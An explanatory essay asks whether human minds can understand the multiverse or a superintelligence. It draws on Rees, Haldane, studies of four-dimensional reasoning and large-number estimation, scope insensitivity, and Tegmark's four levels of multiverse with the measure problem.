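# Can human minds grasp the multiverse or a superintelligence?

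## What grasping an idea involves

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether human understanding has permanent limits. Optimists think that people can, given time, understand anything that any mind could understand. Pessimists reply that the human brain is an organ like any other and evolved for particular tasks, so some truths about the world will always be beyond it. The disagreement is especially sharp over the multiverse (the idea that our universe is one of many) and superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human one).

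Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and former Astronomer Royal, has often argued for the pessimistic view. In *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, an Aeon essay republished by Confluence, he suggests that fully understanding physical reality may need concepts people are as unaware of as a monkey is of Darwinism or meteorology. Human brains have barely changed since our ancestors lived on the African savannah. Rees finds it remarkable that they have made any sense of atoms and galaxies, and he sees no reason to expect them to make sense of everything else.

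Human understanding might reach its limit in cosmology. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *What We Don't Know*, Rees says the bedrock nature of space and time, and the structure of the entire universe, may remain open questions forever. But in *In the beginning*, Rees (2010) expects us to fail first at understanding very complex systems, above all our own brains. He adds that later minds, organic or electronic, may find today's hardest physics easy and still face mysteries of their own.

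The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane voiced this suspicion long before Rees, writing in *Possible Worlds* (1927) that the universe may be "not only queerer than we suppose, but queerer than we can suppose". The same essay contains a fable about barnacles. A barnacle lives stuck to a rock, can touch only what its arms can reach, and sees everything else as flat "visions". Some mathematical barnacles discover that if two of them report the direction of a vision, they can calculate its direction from a third barnacle. The calculation yields an extra coordinate, which they call distance, and when it falls to zero the vision coincides with something they can touch. The barnacles who know mathematics accept the calculation, but almost none of them believes in a third dimension, because none of them can imagine one.

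### Five senses of grasping

Whether those barnacles grasp the third dimension depends on what the word means. It has at least five meanings:

- *Picturing* a thing is having an image of it, as most people have of a cube.
- *Representing* it accurately is having a description or theory that gets its properties right.
- *Explaining* it is knowing why it has those properties and not others.
- *Verifying* a claim about it is establishing that the claim is correct, which a person may manage without knowing why it is correct.
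- *Predicting* it is working out in advance what it will do, or what an observer will see.

People relate to four-dimensional space roughly as the barnacles relate to three-dimensional space. A point in ordinary space has three coordinates. Mathematicians add a fourth, for a direction at right angles to the other three, and keep the rules of geometry the same. This makes it easy to represent a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. If its sides are one unit long, its corners are the points whose four coordinates are each 0 or 1, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between opposite corners is the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, which is 2.

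A four-dimensional cube has 32 edges. A student who copied that number from a book would have an accurate description but no explanation. The explanation is that an edge joins two corners that differ in one coordinate, so four edges meet at each of the 16 corners. Multiplying 16 by four gives 64, but this counts every edge twice, once from each end, so there are 32. Checking the answer takes less insight than explaining it. A clerk who knew no geometry could write each corner as a string of four digits, compare all 120 pairs of corners, and find the 32 pairs that differ in exactly one digit.

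Algebra also lets people predict what they would see if a tesseract passed through our space, as a cube might pass through the surface of a pond, even though they cannot see the tesseract itself. If it arrived flat side first, a cube would appear all at once, stay the same size and vanish. If it arrived corner first, a small tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces) would appear, grow, lose its corners and become an octahedron at the halfway point. The same shapes would then appear in reverse order.

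Grasping an idea can also mean picturing it, which is supposed to be impossible for four-dimensional space. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) note in *The end of science* that mathematicians can describe a tesseract, or four-dimensional cube, exactly, though one may well doubt that they can imagine what it looks like. Haldane held that nobody can strictly imagine four-dimensional space, though it is easy to reason about. But he reported that he could picture a different strange geometry, a curved space in which any two lines on the same plane meet once. He imagined standing on a transparent plane in that space, looking up, and seeing the other side of the plane and the soles of his own boots. He soon began finding intuitive proofs of the geometry's simpler theorems.

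An experiment suggests that practice can do something similar for the fourth dimension. In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008), Aflalo and Graziano gave five adults a computer maze to play at home. Each four-dimensional maze was a corridor with three right-angle bends: one left or right, one up or down, and one in a further direction labelled "hot" and "cold". At the end, the player had to point straight back to the unseen start. Random pointing would miss by 90 degrees on average. A simulated player with perfect three-dimensional reasoning but no four-dimensional reasoning missed by 28 degrees, so only a clearly smaller error would count as four-dimensional skill. One player began at 97 degrees, stuck at about 46 for more than a hundred runs, and then improved quite suddenly to about 16. Three others also did better than the simulated player, ending with average errors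 between 8 and 17 degrees. The fifth had reached 28 degrees when they stopped playing.

Five people are too few to show how common the ability is. Aflalo and Graziano also measured pointing, not mental images, so their players may have pictured nothing at all. Still, the players had acquired a feel for the space that went beyond following a formula, which makes "picturing" seem more like the far end of a range of skills than a gift that people either have or lack.

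### Concepts, representations and intuitions

A concept is a unit of thought that lets a thinker sort cases and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept of a prime number can tell that 7 is prime and 8 is not, and can infer that a prime number of chairs cannot be arranged in a full rectangle with more than one row and more than one column. A dog lacks this concept and would not acquire it from any number of examples.

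Boudry and colleagues distinguish two relations that people tend to conflate when they talk about "understanding". Representational access is a relation between the world and our theories. It is the ability to build an accurate theory or description of something, whether or not it feels intelligible. Imaginative understanding is a relation between our theories and our minds. It is an immediate, intuitive sense of what a theory or description means. Physicists clearly have representational access to the curvature of space-time, since satellite navigation relies on their theory of it, but they cannot imagine that curvature as effortlessly as an apple falling from a tree.

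Quantum mechanics is the standard example of a theory that people can use without much imaginative understanding of it. It predicts experimental results with extreme accuracy, yet Richard Feynman, one of its leading experts, said that nobody understands it. Imaginative understanding comes in degrees here too. Boudry and colleagues say that a beginner can only trust the mathematics and calculate, while an expert often senses that a result must be wrong before finding the mistake. This feel for the theory need not involve a picture, so imaginative understanding includes more than the ability to picture something.

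Rees (2014), in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, distinguishes what a computer can calculate from what a person can grasp. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an intricate pattern defined by a very short rule. A complex number *c*, which corresponds to a point on a plane, belongs to the set if starting from zero and repeatedly squaring the result and adding *c* never sends the results off towards infinity. A modest computer can draw the pattern, but nobody can visualise it from the rule alone. Rees offers this example against the physicist David Deutsch, who denies that human understanding has such limits.

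The example shows that a person can have a complete and exact representation of something without being able to picture it. But this is very different from the case of the monkey and Darwinism. Anyone who follows the recipe has every concept it needs, and people can look at the pattern once the computer has drawn it. The monkey lacks the concepts needed to understand Darwinism, and a diagram would not help.

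### What stands in the way

Things can be "beyond us" for several reasons, most of which are not permanent. Some questions have not been answered yet. Rees recalls in Prospect that fifty years earlier, astronomers were unsure whether there had been a big bang. They can now trace cosmic history back to its first nanosecond. No one knows what happened before that, but better instruments and theories have often answered questions of this kind.

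Other things are too long to work through in one lifetime. A person who checked one step of a proof every second, eight hours a day for fifty years, would get through about 525 million steps. That person could not finish a proof with a billion steps, even if every step were trivial, though a second reader could take over.

Dividing the reading among many people helps less when someone has to fit the parts together in their mind. Boudry and colleagues observe that probably no single scientist understands every detail that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson particle at an enormous collider. The physics community understands it collectively, with each member holding a part. Whether knowledge too complex for one person counts as human understanding depends on whether "human" means a person or a civilisation with its libraries and computers.

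The remaining possibility is that our kind of mind can never grasp something, even with more time, more colleagues and better machines. The philosopher Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure. Only this possibility matches the monkey comparison, but Rees sometimes describes a limit on unaided brains instead. He told Manolis Andriotakis, of the Greek newspaper Kathimerini, that the ten-dimensional spaces of string theory are more than a human brain can handle, so physicists need machines there. Oxford Podcasts, summarizing one of his lectures, gives the stronger claim that human brains may be unable to grasp key aspects of reality even with computers to help.

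Someone stuck on a problem usually cannot tell which of these obstacles is responsible. The monkey is worse off because it does not know there is a problem. If people are in the same position about some part of physics, they have never asked the relevant question, so nobody can give an example of one.

### Two test cases

A multiverse is a collection of universes, or of regions as large as what we can observe, of which ours is one. In *Prospect*, Rees explains that telescopes see only as far as light has had time to travel. Like the horizon around a ship, this limit is not a physical edge, and he expects many more galaxies beyond it. There may also have been many big bangs, each leaving behind a universe that cooled in its own way and perhaps ended up with its own laws. Physicists have proposed several kinds of multiverse, and some require us to believe more than others do. Rees thinks some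 version is likely, and in *Universe may make monkeys of us all*, McGreevy reports him as saying that he would bet on it. Rees also says that the theory behind it may be beyond our imagination. The two opinions are compatible, since a person can have grounds for believing that something exists without being able to picture it or explain it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularize the term "superintelligence", defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to judging wisely and dealing with others. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. The definition allows any substrate, whether a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and does not specify whether the intellect is conscious.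 It excludes companies and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual could, but Bostrom does not count them as intellects, and they do much worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. So the physicists who collectively understand the Higgs boson are not a superintelligence in his sense.

The multiverse is an object, and a very large object can be simple. Rees points out that a huge block of salt is one small arrangement of atoms repeated many times, and that simple equations describe black holes exactly. A multiverse could be far too big to picture or visit and still follow laws that fit on a page. It may be harder to verify than to represent, because no light reaches us from beyond the cosmic horizon.

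A superintelligence would probably be complex, like the brains that Rees expects to be the first things we fail to understand, and it might understand things that people do not. Grasping it could therefore mean knowing how it works or knowing what it knows. Engineers with a complete record of its parts would have an accurate representation of the machine, but they might still be unable to predict what it would conclude about a problem or to follow its reasons. Unlike a multiverse, it might be able to explain some of those reasons to them.

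## How people understand very large numbers

A multiverse would be far too large to picture, but people lose their sense of size at scales much smaller than the observable universe. Many adults misjudge how much larger a billion is than a million.

To study how people understand large numbers, psychologists usually label the two ends of a blank number line and ask people to mark where another number belongs. If the ends are one thousand and one billion, one million belongs almost at the left end, because a billion is a thousand millions. On a one-metre line, it should be one millimetre from the end. In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) gave American adults tasks of this kind. About half spaced the numbers correctly, and nearly all the others put one million about halfway along, where 500 million belongs.

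The people who put one million near the middle of a line from one thousand to one billion spaced numbers evenly within each half, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were equal steps, like one, two and three. Someone following that rule puts 500 million three-quarters of the way along and 10 million only just past the middle. The position of 10 million distinguishes this rule from an older theory that people sense numbers on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same length. A logarithmic line also has one million near the midpoint, but it has 10 million two-thirds of the way along. These people therefore seem to have made the mistake because of the number words, not because they sense quantity logarithmically.

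Accounts of the study differ on how common the mistake was. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise* (Guay, Chandler and colleagues, 2016) puts it at 40% of participants. Elizabeth Landau, in Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, gives about 35% and cautions that the samples were not large. She also reports that people in Landy's research did no better when numbers were written out with all their zeros than when they were written in words.

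A mark on a line is only indirect evidence of what someone understands. Chesney and Matthews (2013) suspected that people can have a sound sense of quantity and still misread the symbols, so they gave educated adults the task with numbers in several formats. Large numbers do not always make people less accurate, either. In an experiment described in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, people did as well with numbers up to 100 million as with numbers up to 1,000. They may have mentally dropped the zeros, treating 40 million out of 100 million as 40 out of 100. The line also ended at 100 million, so nobody had to compare a million with a billion, which is the comparison Landy and colleagues found people had trouble with.

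### Teaching people the sizes

A short lesson can correct the mistake. Guay and colleagues gave students a five-foot string, told them that a billion bacteria would fit along it side by side, and asked them to colour the length a million would cover. On average the students coloured almost 10% of the string. The right answer is 0.1%, or about a sixteenth of an inch. The instructor then had them fold the string in half, so that each half stood for 500 million, and asked whether 500 of their coloured patches would fit in one half.

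Fifty-two students at the University of Richmond took part. Half did the ten-minute exercise and half watched an unrelated video. All of them placed numbers on lines and rated the impact of government spending cuts beforehand, straight afterwards and eight weeks later. Both groups got better at the number line. The exercise group improved more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Attempting the number-line task seems to have been enough to make many students correct themselves.

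The results were different for ratings of spending cuts. One item described a cut of $58 billion, or about 4%, to a federal deficit of $1.33 trillion. Students who had done the string exercise lowered their ratings by three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large change, while the video group's ratings hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few students. The video group had apparently learned where to place a million but did not apply that knowledge when reading about a budget.

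Geology and astronomy teachers face a similar problem. Students can often put the main events of the Earth's history in order but have little idea how far apart they were. Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2016), in *Dealing with Big Numbers*, tried a remedy with 80 undergraduates. Some of them worked through ten timelines, each one metre long, starting with their own lives and ending with the 4.6 billion years since the Earth formed. On each new line they marked where all the earlier ones would begin. They divided the line's total years by 100 to find how many years one centimetre represented, then divided each earlier span by that number. On the last line, a centimetre represents 46 million years. The 65 million years since the dinosaurs disappeared take up 1.4 centimetres, and all of recorded history takes up about a thousandth of a millimetre.

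The other students spent the same time on a puzzle in which they put the events in order. Everyone then did a second lesson, by one method or the other, on distances from the Earth out to the dwarf planet Makemake. Students who had learned distances with the nested lines placed planets more accurately than those who had only put them in order. For geological time, the nested lines clearly helped only the students who had used them in both lessons. The groups did equally well on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. The gain may be narrower than it looks, because the tests came straight after the lessons and marking a line is much more like the nested-line lesson than the puzzle.

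Many of the students put the dinosaurs near the middle of the line, over two billion years ago, but the first dinosaurs appeared about 230 million years ago. Resnick and colleagues think that people sort unfamiliar magnitudes into a few rough categories, such as "big" and "really big", and guess near the middle of a category when they do not know the figure. Trouble with ratios does not explain the mistakes, because every student had scored at least 80% on a test of proportional reasoning.

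### Paying for birds

Similarly, when economists ask what people would pay to protect nature, the answer often hardly rises with the amount protected, a pattern known as scope insensitivity. The best-known example comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, in which Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people at two shopping malls what they would pay for nets to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in open ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

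Each group gave about 285 usable answers, which varied so widely that the study could have missed a real difference of $20 or $30. But even that difference would be small for a hundredfold increase in the number of birds. Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected the authorities to use surveys like this to work out what it owed. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, says the company put no pressure on them. In a foreword to the 2010 edition, he notes a different problem, which is that each person saw only one number, whereas shoppers can compare what is on offer. Someone given only the figure of 2,000 birds can't tell whether that is a lot.

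Later results are mixed. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) cites a review in which 32 of 59 studies of this general kind found an effect of scope and 27 did not. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and its main analysis did not clearly show whether scope had an effect.

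Chung's own experiment had a more encouraging result. He showed 246 people, mostly students in London, a nine-minute tour of the Amazon rainforest on either a tablet or a virtual-reality headset. They then said how much they would pay to protect 20% of the forest and how much to protect 50%. The median offer was £3 for 20% and £5 for 50% in both formats. Chung estimated that 10% more forest raised the average offer by about 6%. However, everyone valued both amounts, and no group got a plain written description, so the chance to compare the amounts may have helped more than the pictures did.

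None of this shows that people misunderstand the numbers. Someone may know that 200,000 is a hundred times 2,000 and still offer $25, because that is what they give to good causes. Chung lists other explanations, including the "warm glow" people get from contributing at all. So scope insensitivity is weaker evidence about how people understand numbers than their placing a million in the middle of a number line.

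### Familiar units and where they run out

Converting a large number into familiar units makes its size easier to grasp. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a million seconds is about 11.6 days, and a billion seconds is about 31.7 years. Few people have counted a million of anything, but most people can remember what they were doing twelve days ago, and most adults have some sense of how long three decades is.

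Researchers at Microsoft and Columbia University have tested comparisons of this sort, such as that the 300 million firearms Americans own come to about one per person. Landau reports that the comparisons helped people remember unfamiliar figures, estimate new ones and spot numbers that someone had altered. But the unit has to be familiar. Microsoft's search engine once described Argentina as about ten times the size of Nevada, which doesn't help people who don't know how big Nevada is.

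Even the largest familiar units are too small to make some numbers imaginable. A trillion seconds is about 31,700 years, nearly six times as long as recorded history. The longest natural unit of time is the age of the universe, about 13.8 billion years, or 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds (4.4 multiplied by ten 17 times). But 10³⁰ seconds is more than two trillion times the age of the universe, and two trillion is itself too large to imagine.

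Some numbers are so large that converting them into bigger units doesn't make them easier to grasp. If a number of seconds is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, converting it into ages of the universe removes only about 18 of the zeros. Cosmologists' estimates of how far away an identical copy of you would be in an infinite universe are numbers of this kind. The writer and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1982) was amused by the idea that doomsday might feel closer in a million years than in a billion, and asked who could have a gut reaction to the difference between two huge numbers.

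### Calculating without a feel for size

People who have no such reaction, or who put a million halfway to a billion, can still calculate correctly once they learn the rule. To multiply two numbers in scientific notation, they multiply the front parts and add the exponents. Light travels about 3 × 10⁸ metres in a second, so in 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds it travels 13.2 × 10²⁵, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶, metres.

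Notation also exposes mistakes that intuition misses, including one in the string exercise. A typical bacterium is about 10⁻⁶ metres across and five feet is about 1.5 metres, so the string would hold roughly 1.5 million bacteria. A billion would stretch for about a kilometre. The researchers who designed the lesson had mistaken a number close to a million for a billion, although the students still learned the right proportion between the two.

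Writing numbers as powers of ten can mislead people who do not know the rules. The exponents in 10⁶ and 10⁹ differ by only three, so the numbers look close together. Landau mentions unpublished work in which Landy found that powers of ten could confuse people even more than number words.

People depend on symbols for quite small numbers as well as large ones. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) argue in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* that people have concepts of exact numbers only as far as they can count in words, and earlier research suggested that this dependence begins just above four. Relying on symbols for large numbers therefore does not mean that people fail to understand them, since by that standard hardly anyone would understand the number seventeen.

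A better argument for treating a feel for size as part of understanding is that a concept is supposed to let people draw inferences, and people without a feel for size often fail to draw them. In Guay and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the students who made large errors on the number line called a 5% budget cut "large" or "huge", compared with fewer than 10% of the others. The same failure could do more damage in arguments that depend on enormous numbers, as some arguments about AI do.

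Yet those students could have reached the right answer by dividing one number by the other. With a feel for size, they would have known the answer without calculating, or realized that they needed to calculate. Such a feel is valuable for decisions, which people usually make without calculating, but people can build an accurate theory without it. They can also develop it later, by working with the numbers. Priyamvada Natarajan, a Yale astronomer who works on black holes, told Landau that she probably has a better sense of the mass of the sun than of an ounce.

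## What can be understood about the multiverse

The multiverse is hard to grasp partly because nobody has a feel for its size, and partly because physicists use the word for several different things. *Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003) sorts these into four levels: regions of space too far away to see, regions with different constants of nature, the branches of quantum mechanics, and a universe for every mathematical structure. Max Tegmark, a physicist, believes in all four, but each level rests on its own assumptions, so a person can accept the first and doubt the rest.

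### Regions beyond the horizon

The most distant objects anyone can see are about 4 × 10²⁶ metres away. Tegmark's Level I multiverse consists of other regions of that size in the same space, with the same laws of physics but different arrangements of matter. To understand it, a person needs only the ideas that space continues far beyond what we can see and that matter fills it fairly evenly. Tegmark cites evidence for both. Patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the big bang, fit a flat space that does not close up on itself. Maps of galaxies show clusters and superclusters but no structures larger than about 10²⁴ metres.

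If space is infinite and the early universe scattered matter at random, every possible arrangement of matter occurs somewhere, including other Earths with copies of us. Tegmark admits that his gut reaction is disbelief, but a copy of the Earth is easy to picture because it looks exactly like the Earth.

Level I is harder to verify than to picture. In Scientific American's *Does the Multiverse Really Exist?*, George Ellis, a cosmologist who doubts most claims about the multiverse, accepts that there are many regions like ours past the horizon. He thinks nearly all his colleagues accept this too. But he says space might close up on some much larger scale, or matter might run out. The copies exist only if neither is true, or at least if space is large enough to contain them.

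### How far away is a copy?

Tegmark estimates the distance to a copy by counting arrangements. His *Scientific American* article "Parallel Universes" begins with a two-dimensional toy universe that has room for four particles. Each site is either filled or empty, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 arrangements. If seventeen such universes are laid side by side like tiles, at least two must match. Sixteen tiles make a block four tiles wide, so a copy of any given tile should be roughly four widths away.

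This is only approximate, because the seventeenth tile need not repeat the first. If all arrangements are equally likely, a given one has a 64% chance of turning up among the next 16 tiles.

At temperatures below 100 million degrees, our observable region has room for about 10¹¹⁸ protons. If each proton's place can be filled or empty, there are 2^(10¹¹⁸) possible arrangements. Since 2¹⁰ is about 10³, that number is about 10^(3 × 10¹¹⁷), or a 1 followed by 3 × 10¹¹⁷ zeros. A cube made of that many regions would be about 10^(10¹¹⁷) regions wide, because taking the cube root divides the number of zeros by three. Each region is about 10²⁷ metres across, so converting the width to metres adds 27 more zeros. Tegmark rounds the width to 10^(10¹¹⁸) metres.

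A light year is about 10¹⁶ metres, so converting the distance from metres to light years removes 16 zeros. But the number of zeros is 118 digits long, and subtracting 16 changes only the last two digits. The estimate is far too rough to fix those digits, so it makes no difference whether the distance is in metres, light years or widths of a proton.

Changing the number of sites changes the distance enormously. Tegmark's book chapter puts the number of sites at 10¹¹⁵, not 10¹¹⁸, which reduces the distance from 10^(10¹¹⁸) to 10^(10¹¹⁵). The larger figure has a thousand times as many zeros, and equals a thousand copies of the smaller one multiplied together. Switching between metres and light years matters far less than this change in the exponent, contrary to what ordinary experience with numbers suggests.

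Both figures are for a copy of everything we can see. A copy of one person should be much closer, at about 10^(10²⁸) metres in the magazine and 10^(10²⁹) in the book. Tegmark thinks even these distances are probably too large, because the processes that form planets and drive evolution make people much more likely than a random scattering of particles would.

### Regions with other constants

Level II comes from the theory of inflation, which says that a tiny speck of space expanded enormously in a fraction of a second. *The Case for Parallel Universes* contains replies to Ellis by Tegmark and the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin. Vilenkin explains that inflation can end at different times in different places. The scattered patches where it ends grow into bubbles, while the space between them keeps inflating and produces more bubbles. Physicists call this eternal inflation. We live inside one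 bubble and could never reach another, because the space between them expands too fast to cross.

Conditions may vary from bubble to bubble. Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, compares people to a fish that has never left the ocean and mistakes the properties of water for universal laws, not realising that water can also be ice or steam. Space might also have different phases, which could differ in their particles, the masses of those particles, or the number of dimensions. String theory, an unconfirmed theory of the basic constituents of matter, may allow about 10⁵⁰⁰ such phases.

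Anyone who follows the comparison with water has a fair idea of what Level II is. Explaining the constants of nature is harder, because physicists had hoped to derive them from some deeper theory. If Level II exists, some of the constants can't be derived that way, and Tegmark says physicists will only ever be able to calculate how likely various values are.

Tegmark would explain the mass of the proton the way we explain the mass of the Sun. The Sun weighs 2.0 × 10³⁰ kilograms. Life as we know it on Earth needs it to weigh between 1.6 and 2.4 × 10³⁰, and stars range from about 10²⁹ to 10³². Nobody looks for a law that makes the Sun's mass suitable, because there are a great many stars and people could only have evolved near one that suited them. Similarly, if protons were 0.2% heavier, they would decay and there would be no stable atoms, so nobody could observe a universe like that.

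This explains why people find themselves somewhere habitable, if other places exist. Astronomers can see other stars but not other bubble universes.

### The branches of quantum mechanics

Physicists describe a quantum system by its wavefunction, a mathematical object that changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. The equation often leads to a superposition, a combination of states that seem to exclude each other, such as an atom spinning both "up" and "down". But a person who measures the spin always finds one or the other. Physicists have traditionally accounted for this with a second rule, that the wavefunction "collapses" to a single result when someone makes a measurement.

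In 1957 Hugh Everett, a doctoral student at Princeton, proposed dropping the second rule. Schrödinger's equation then applies to the observer as well as the atom, and after the measurement the wavefunction contains an observer who saw "up" and another who saw "down". These are the branches of Level III, which others later named "many worlds". *Many Worlds in Context* (Tegmark, 2009) points out that Everett assumed only that the equation always holds, and that the branches follow from this without an added rule about the world splitting.

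Tegmark distinguishes a bird's view of a theory from a frog's. The bird is a mathematician who studies the equations from outside and sees one wavefunction changing smoothly and predictably. The frog lives in the world the equations describe and sees a series of results that look random.

He illustrates this without quantum mechanics. Suppose doctors copy you in your sleep and put the two copies in rooms numbered 0 and 1. Even if you know exactly what the doctors will do, you cannot predict which number you will see when you wake. If they repeat this with every copy, after ten rounds there will be 1,024 people, each with a list of ten digits, and 912 of them will have between three and seven ones. To most of the 1,024, the digits will look like coin tosses, even though nothing random has happened.

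Everett needed an account like this to answer the physicist Bryce DeWitt, who agreed that Everett's thesis was consistent but complained in a letter that his own experience contradicted it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics* recounts, DeWitt wrote, "I simply do not branch." Everett replied that, according to the theory, no observer would ever be aware of branching.

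In this reasoning, an observer is a machine with a memory. If the machine measures an atom that is "up", it records "up" and, when asked whether it got a single definite result, answers yes. If the atom is "down", it records "down" and also answers yes. Schrödinger's equation is linear, so a combination of two starting states leads to the same combination of their outcomes. A machine that measures an atom in a superposition will therefore answer yes too. No branch contains a memory of both results, so no one feels the branching. Physics similarly explains why people shouldn't expect to feel the Earth turning.

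Everett's reply resolves DeWitt's objection, but it is not evidence that the branches exist, since a theory with collapse predicts the same experience. An experiment could in principle distinguish the two theories by making the branches of an entire observer interfere with each other, which would be impossible after a collapse. This would be extraordinarily difficult, because a collision with one air molecule is enough to prevent this interference.

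The probabilities are harder to account for. Measuring an atom that is more likely to be "up" than "down" still produces two kinds of result, and counting branches would make them equally likely. Everett got the right probabilities by weighting each branch by the square of its amplitude, a number attached to it in the wavefunction. He thought consistency required this rule. According to the encyclopedia, however, a rule based on counting would have been just as consistent but would not have matched what physicists observe.

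### What physicists make of it

Level III is mainly hard to picture, because the wavefunction belongs to an abstract space with infinitely many dimensions. Physicists can write it down and calculate with it, but they disagree about what it describes. In 2025 *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 responses, including some from people at a conference. *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of Nature's report, lists the Copenhagen interpretation, the practical approach that most textbooks take, as the most popular view, with 36%. Another 17% chose "epistemic" views, on which quantum mechanics describes what people know and not the world itself. Many worlds came third with 15%.

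Only 24% of respondents thought that their favourite interpretation was correct, while the rest considered it adequate or useful in some circumstances. When asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits in a two-slit screen, 31% said yes, 14% said no and 48% said the question was meaningless. Some people who had chosen the same interpretation gave conflicting answers to the follow-up questions.

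Fewer than one in ten of those e-mailed took part, so the percentages may not hold for physicists in general. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that views varied at every career stage, so the disagreement is not just between generations. Even those most interested in Everett's ideas disagree about them. At a 2007 conference on his theory, Tegmark asked whether people were comfortable saying that parallel universes are as real as ours, and only 14 of 48 said yes.

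The interpretations of quantum mechanics predict broadly the same results, so experiments have not yet been able to choose between them. This explains a century of disagreement more simply than a limit of the human mind does, since a cleverer physicist with the same data would have the same problem. In the survey, 58% of respondents expected experiments to help decide.

### Every mathematical structure

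Level IV is the most speculative. A mathematical structure is a set of things with relations between them, such as the whole numbers with addition, or the corners and edges of a tesseract. Tegmark assumes that our world is a mathematical structure in every detail, and that all other mathematical structures exist in the same sense. The physicist John Wheeler asked why these particular equations govern our world and not others. If Tegmark's assumptions are right, the other equations govern other worlds.

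Tegmark points out that a whole collection can be simpler than one of its members. A few lines of computer code can print every whole number in turn, but most numbers with a billion digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. So Level IV, which sounds like the most complicated possibility of all, could take fewer words to state than a theory with far less in it.

Level IV is hard to represent. At the other levels it is clear what is claimed to exist, such as another Earth, a heavier proton or a second result. It is much less clear what it would mean for a tesseract to exist physically as well as mathematically. Tegmark says that a structure exists physically if some part of it is self-aware and perceives itself as living in a real world, but this does not cover a tesseract, which has no self-aware part. Ellis objects that nobody knows what kind of existence Tegmark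 has in mind.

### The measure problem

To predict anything from an accurate description of a multiverse, we would also need to know what fraction of its regions has a given property. In Tegmark's example from Level I, when cosmologists reject a model of curved space with 99.9% confidence, they mean that if the model were true, fewer than one in a thousand regions would show the pattern we see in the microwave background. If there are infinitely many regions, the fraction can depend on how one counts them.

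Imagine infinitely many coins showing heads and infinitely many showing tails. If someone lists them as head, tail, repeating for ever, heads make up half the list. If someone else lists the same coins as head, head, tail, repeating for ever, heads make up two thirds. Both lists include every coin. The hundredth tail, for example, is 200th on the first list and 300th on the second.

With fifty heads and fifty tails, the second person would run out of heads after 25 rounds and finish with a long run of tails. An infinite supply never runs out, so the fraction of heads is undefined until someone chooses an order. Alan Guth, one of the physicists who developed inflation, makes the same point about odd and even numbers in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. In eternal inflation, everything that can happen happens infinitely often, so calculating how common something is means dividing infinity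 by infinity.

*Global structure of the multiverse and the measure problem* (2013) finds that the answer is still ambiguous even if events are counted in the order they happen, which seems the natural way to count them. To see how this could be, suppose the coins land in pairs, each head one minute before its tail, and the number of new pairs doubles every minute. Whenever someone stops to count, the newest batch is the largest and only its heads have landed, so heads make up about two thirds of the total. Waiting longer does not help, because there is always a newer and larger batch. But someone whose clock put both coins of a pair at the same moment would find that half were heads. New regions also multiply exponentially in eternal inflation, and relativity does not single out one clock as correct for the whole of space.

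Physicists call a rule for this counting a measure, and they have tried many. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) describes a simple infinite universe in which no measure can satisfy two basic requirements of coherence. In some more realistic models, measures can satisfy both requirements, but those measures have other faults. Tegmark calls the problem of choosing a measure mild at Level I, severe at Level II and horrendous at Level IV. In *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011), he concedes that, strictly speaking, inflation makes no testable predictions until someone solves this problem.

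The measure problem is a gap in the theory, not a failure of imagination. The coins are easy to imagine, and a mind that could picture infinite space as easily as we picture a room would still have to choose an order. The missing rule may depend on a concept that people cannot form, but nothing in the problem suggests this. People have stated the problem exactly and proved that certain solutions fail.

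### Should the truth seem strange?

Tegmark thinks that what puts most people off the multiverse is none of this, but simply that it seems too weird to be true. His reply is an argument about evolution:

1. Natural selection gave people intuitions about the physics that mattered to their ancestors' survival.
2. That was the physics of medium-sized objects at moderate speeds and temperatures.
3. A fundamental theory must also be right about conditions far outside that range.
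4. Intuitions that developed in one range are unreliable outside it.
5. So the true theory will probably seem strange to us.

The fourth premise needs the most support, and Tegmark defends it with cases from the history of physics in which intuition failed. Time slows down at high speeds, tiny particles can be in several places at once, and very cold liquid helium can flow upwards. These cases are selective, since some everyday expectations have held up so far, such as that effects do not come before their causes. But intuition has failed often enough that nobody should rely on it to reject a theory of the whole universe.

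Rees starts from a similar premise and suggests that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding. Tegmark concludes more modestly that the true theory may feel wrong to people even though they can write it down and test it, as happened with relativity. The feeling may also fade, as it seems to have done for some of the players who practised in four-dimensional mazes.

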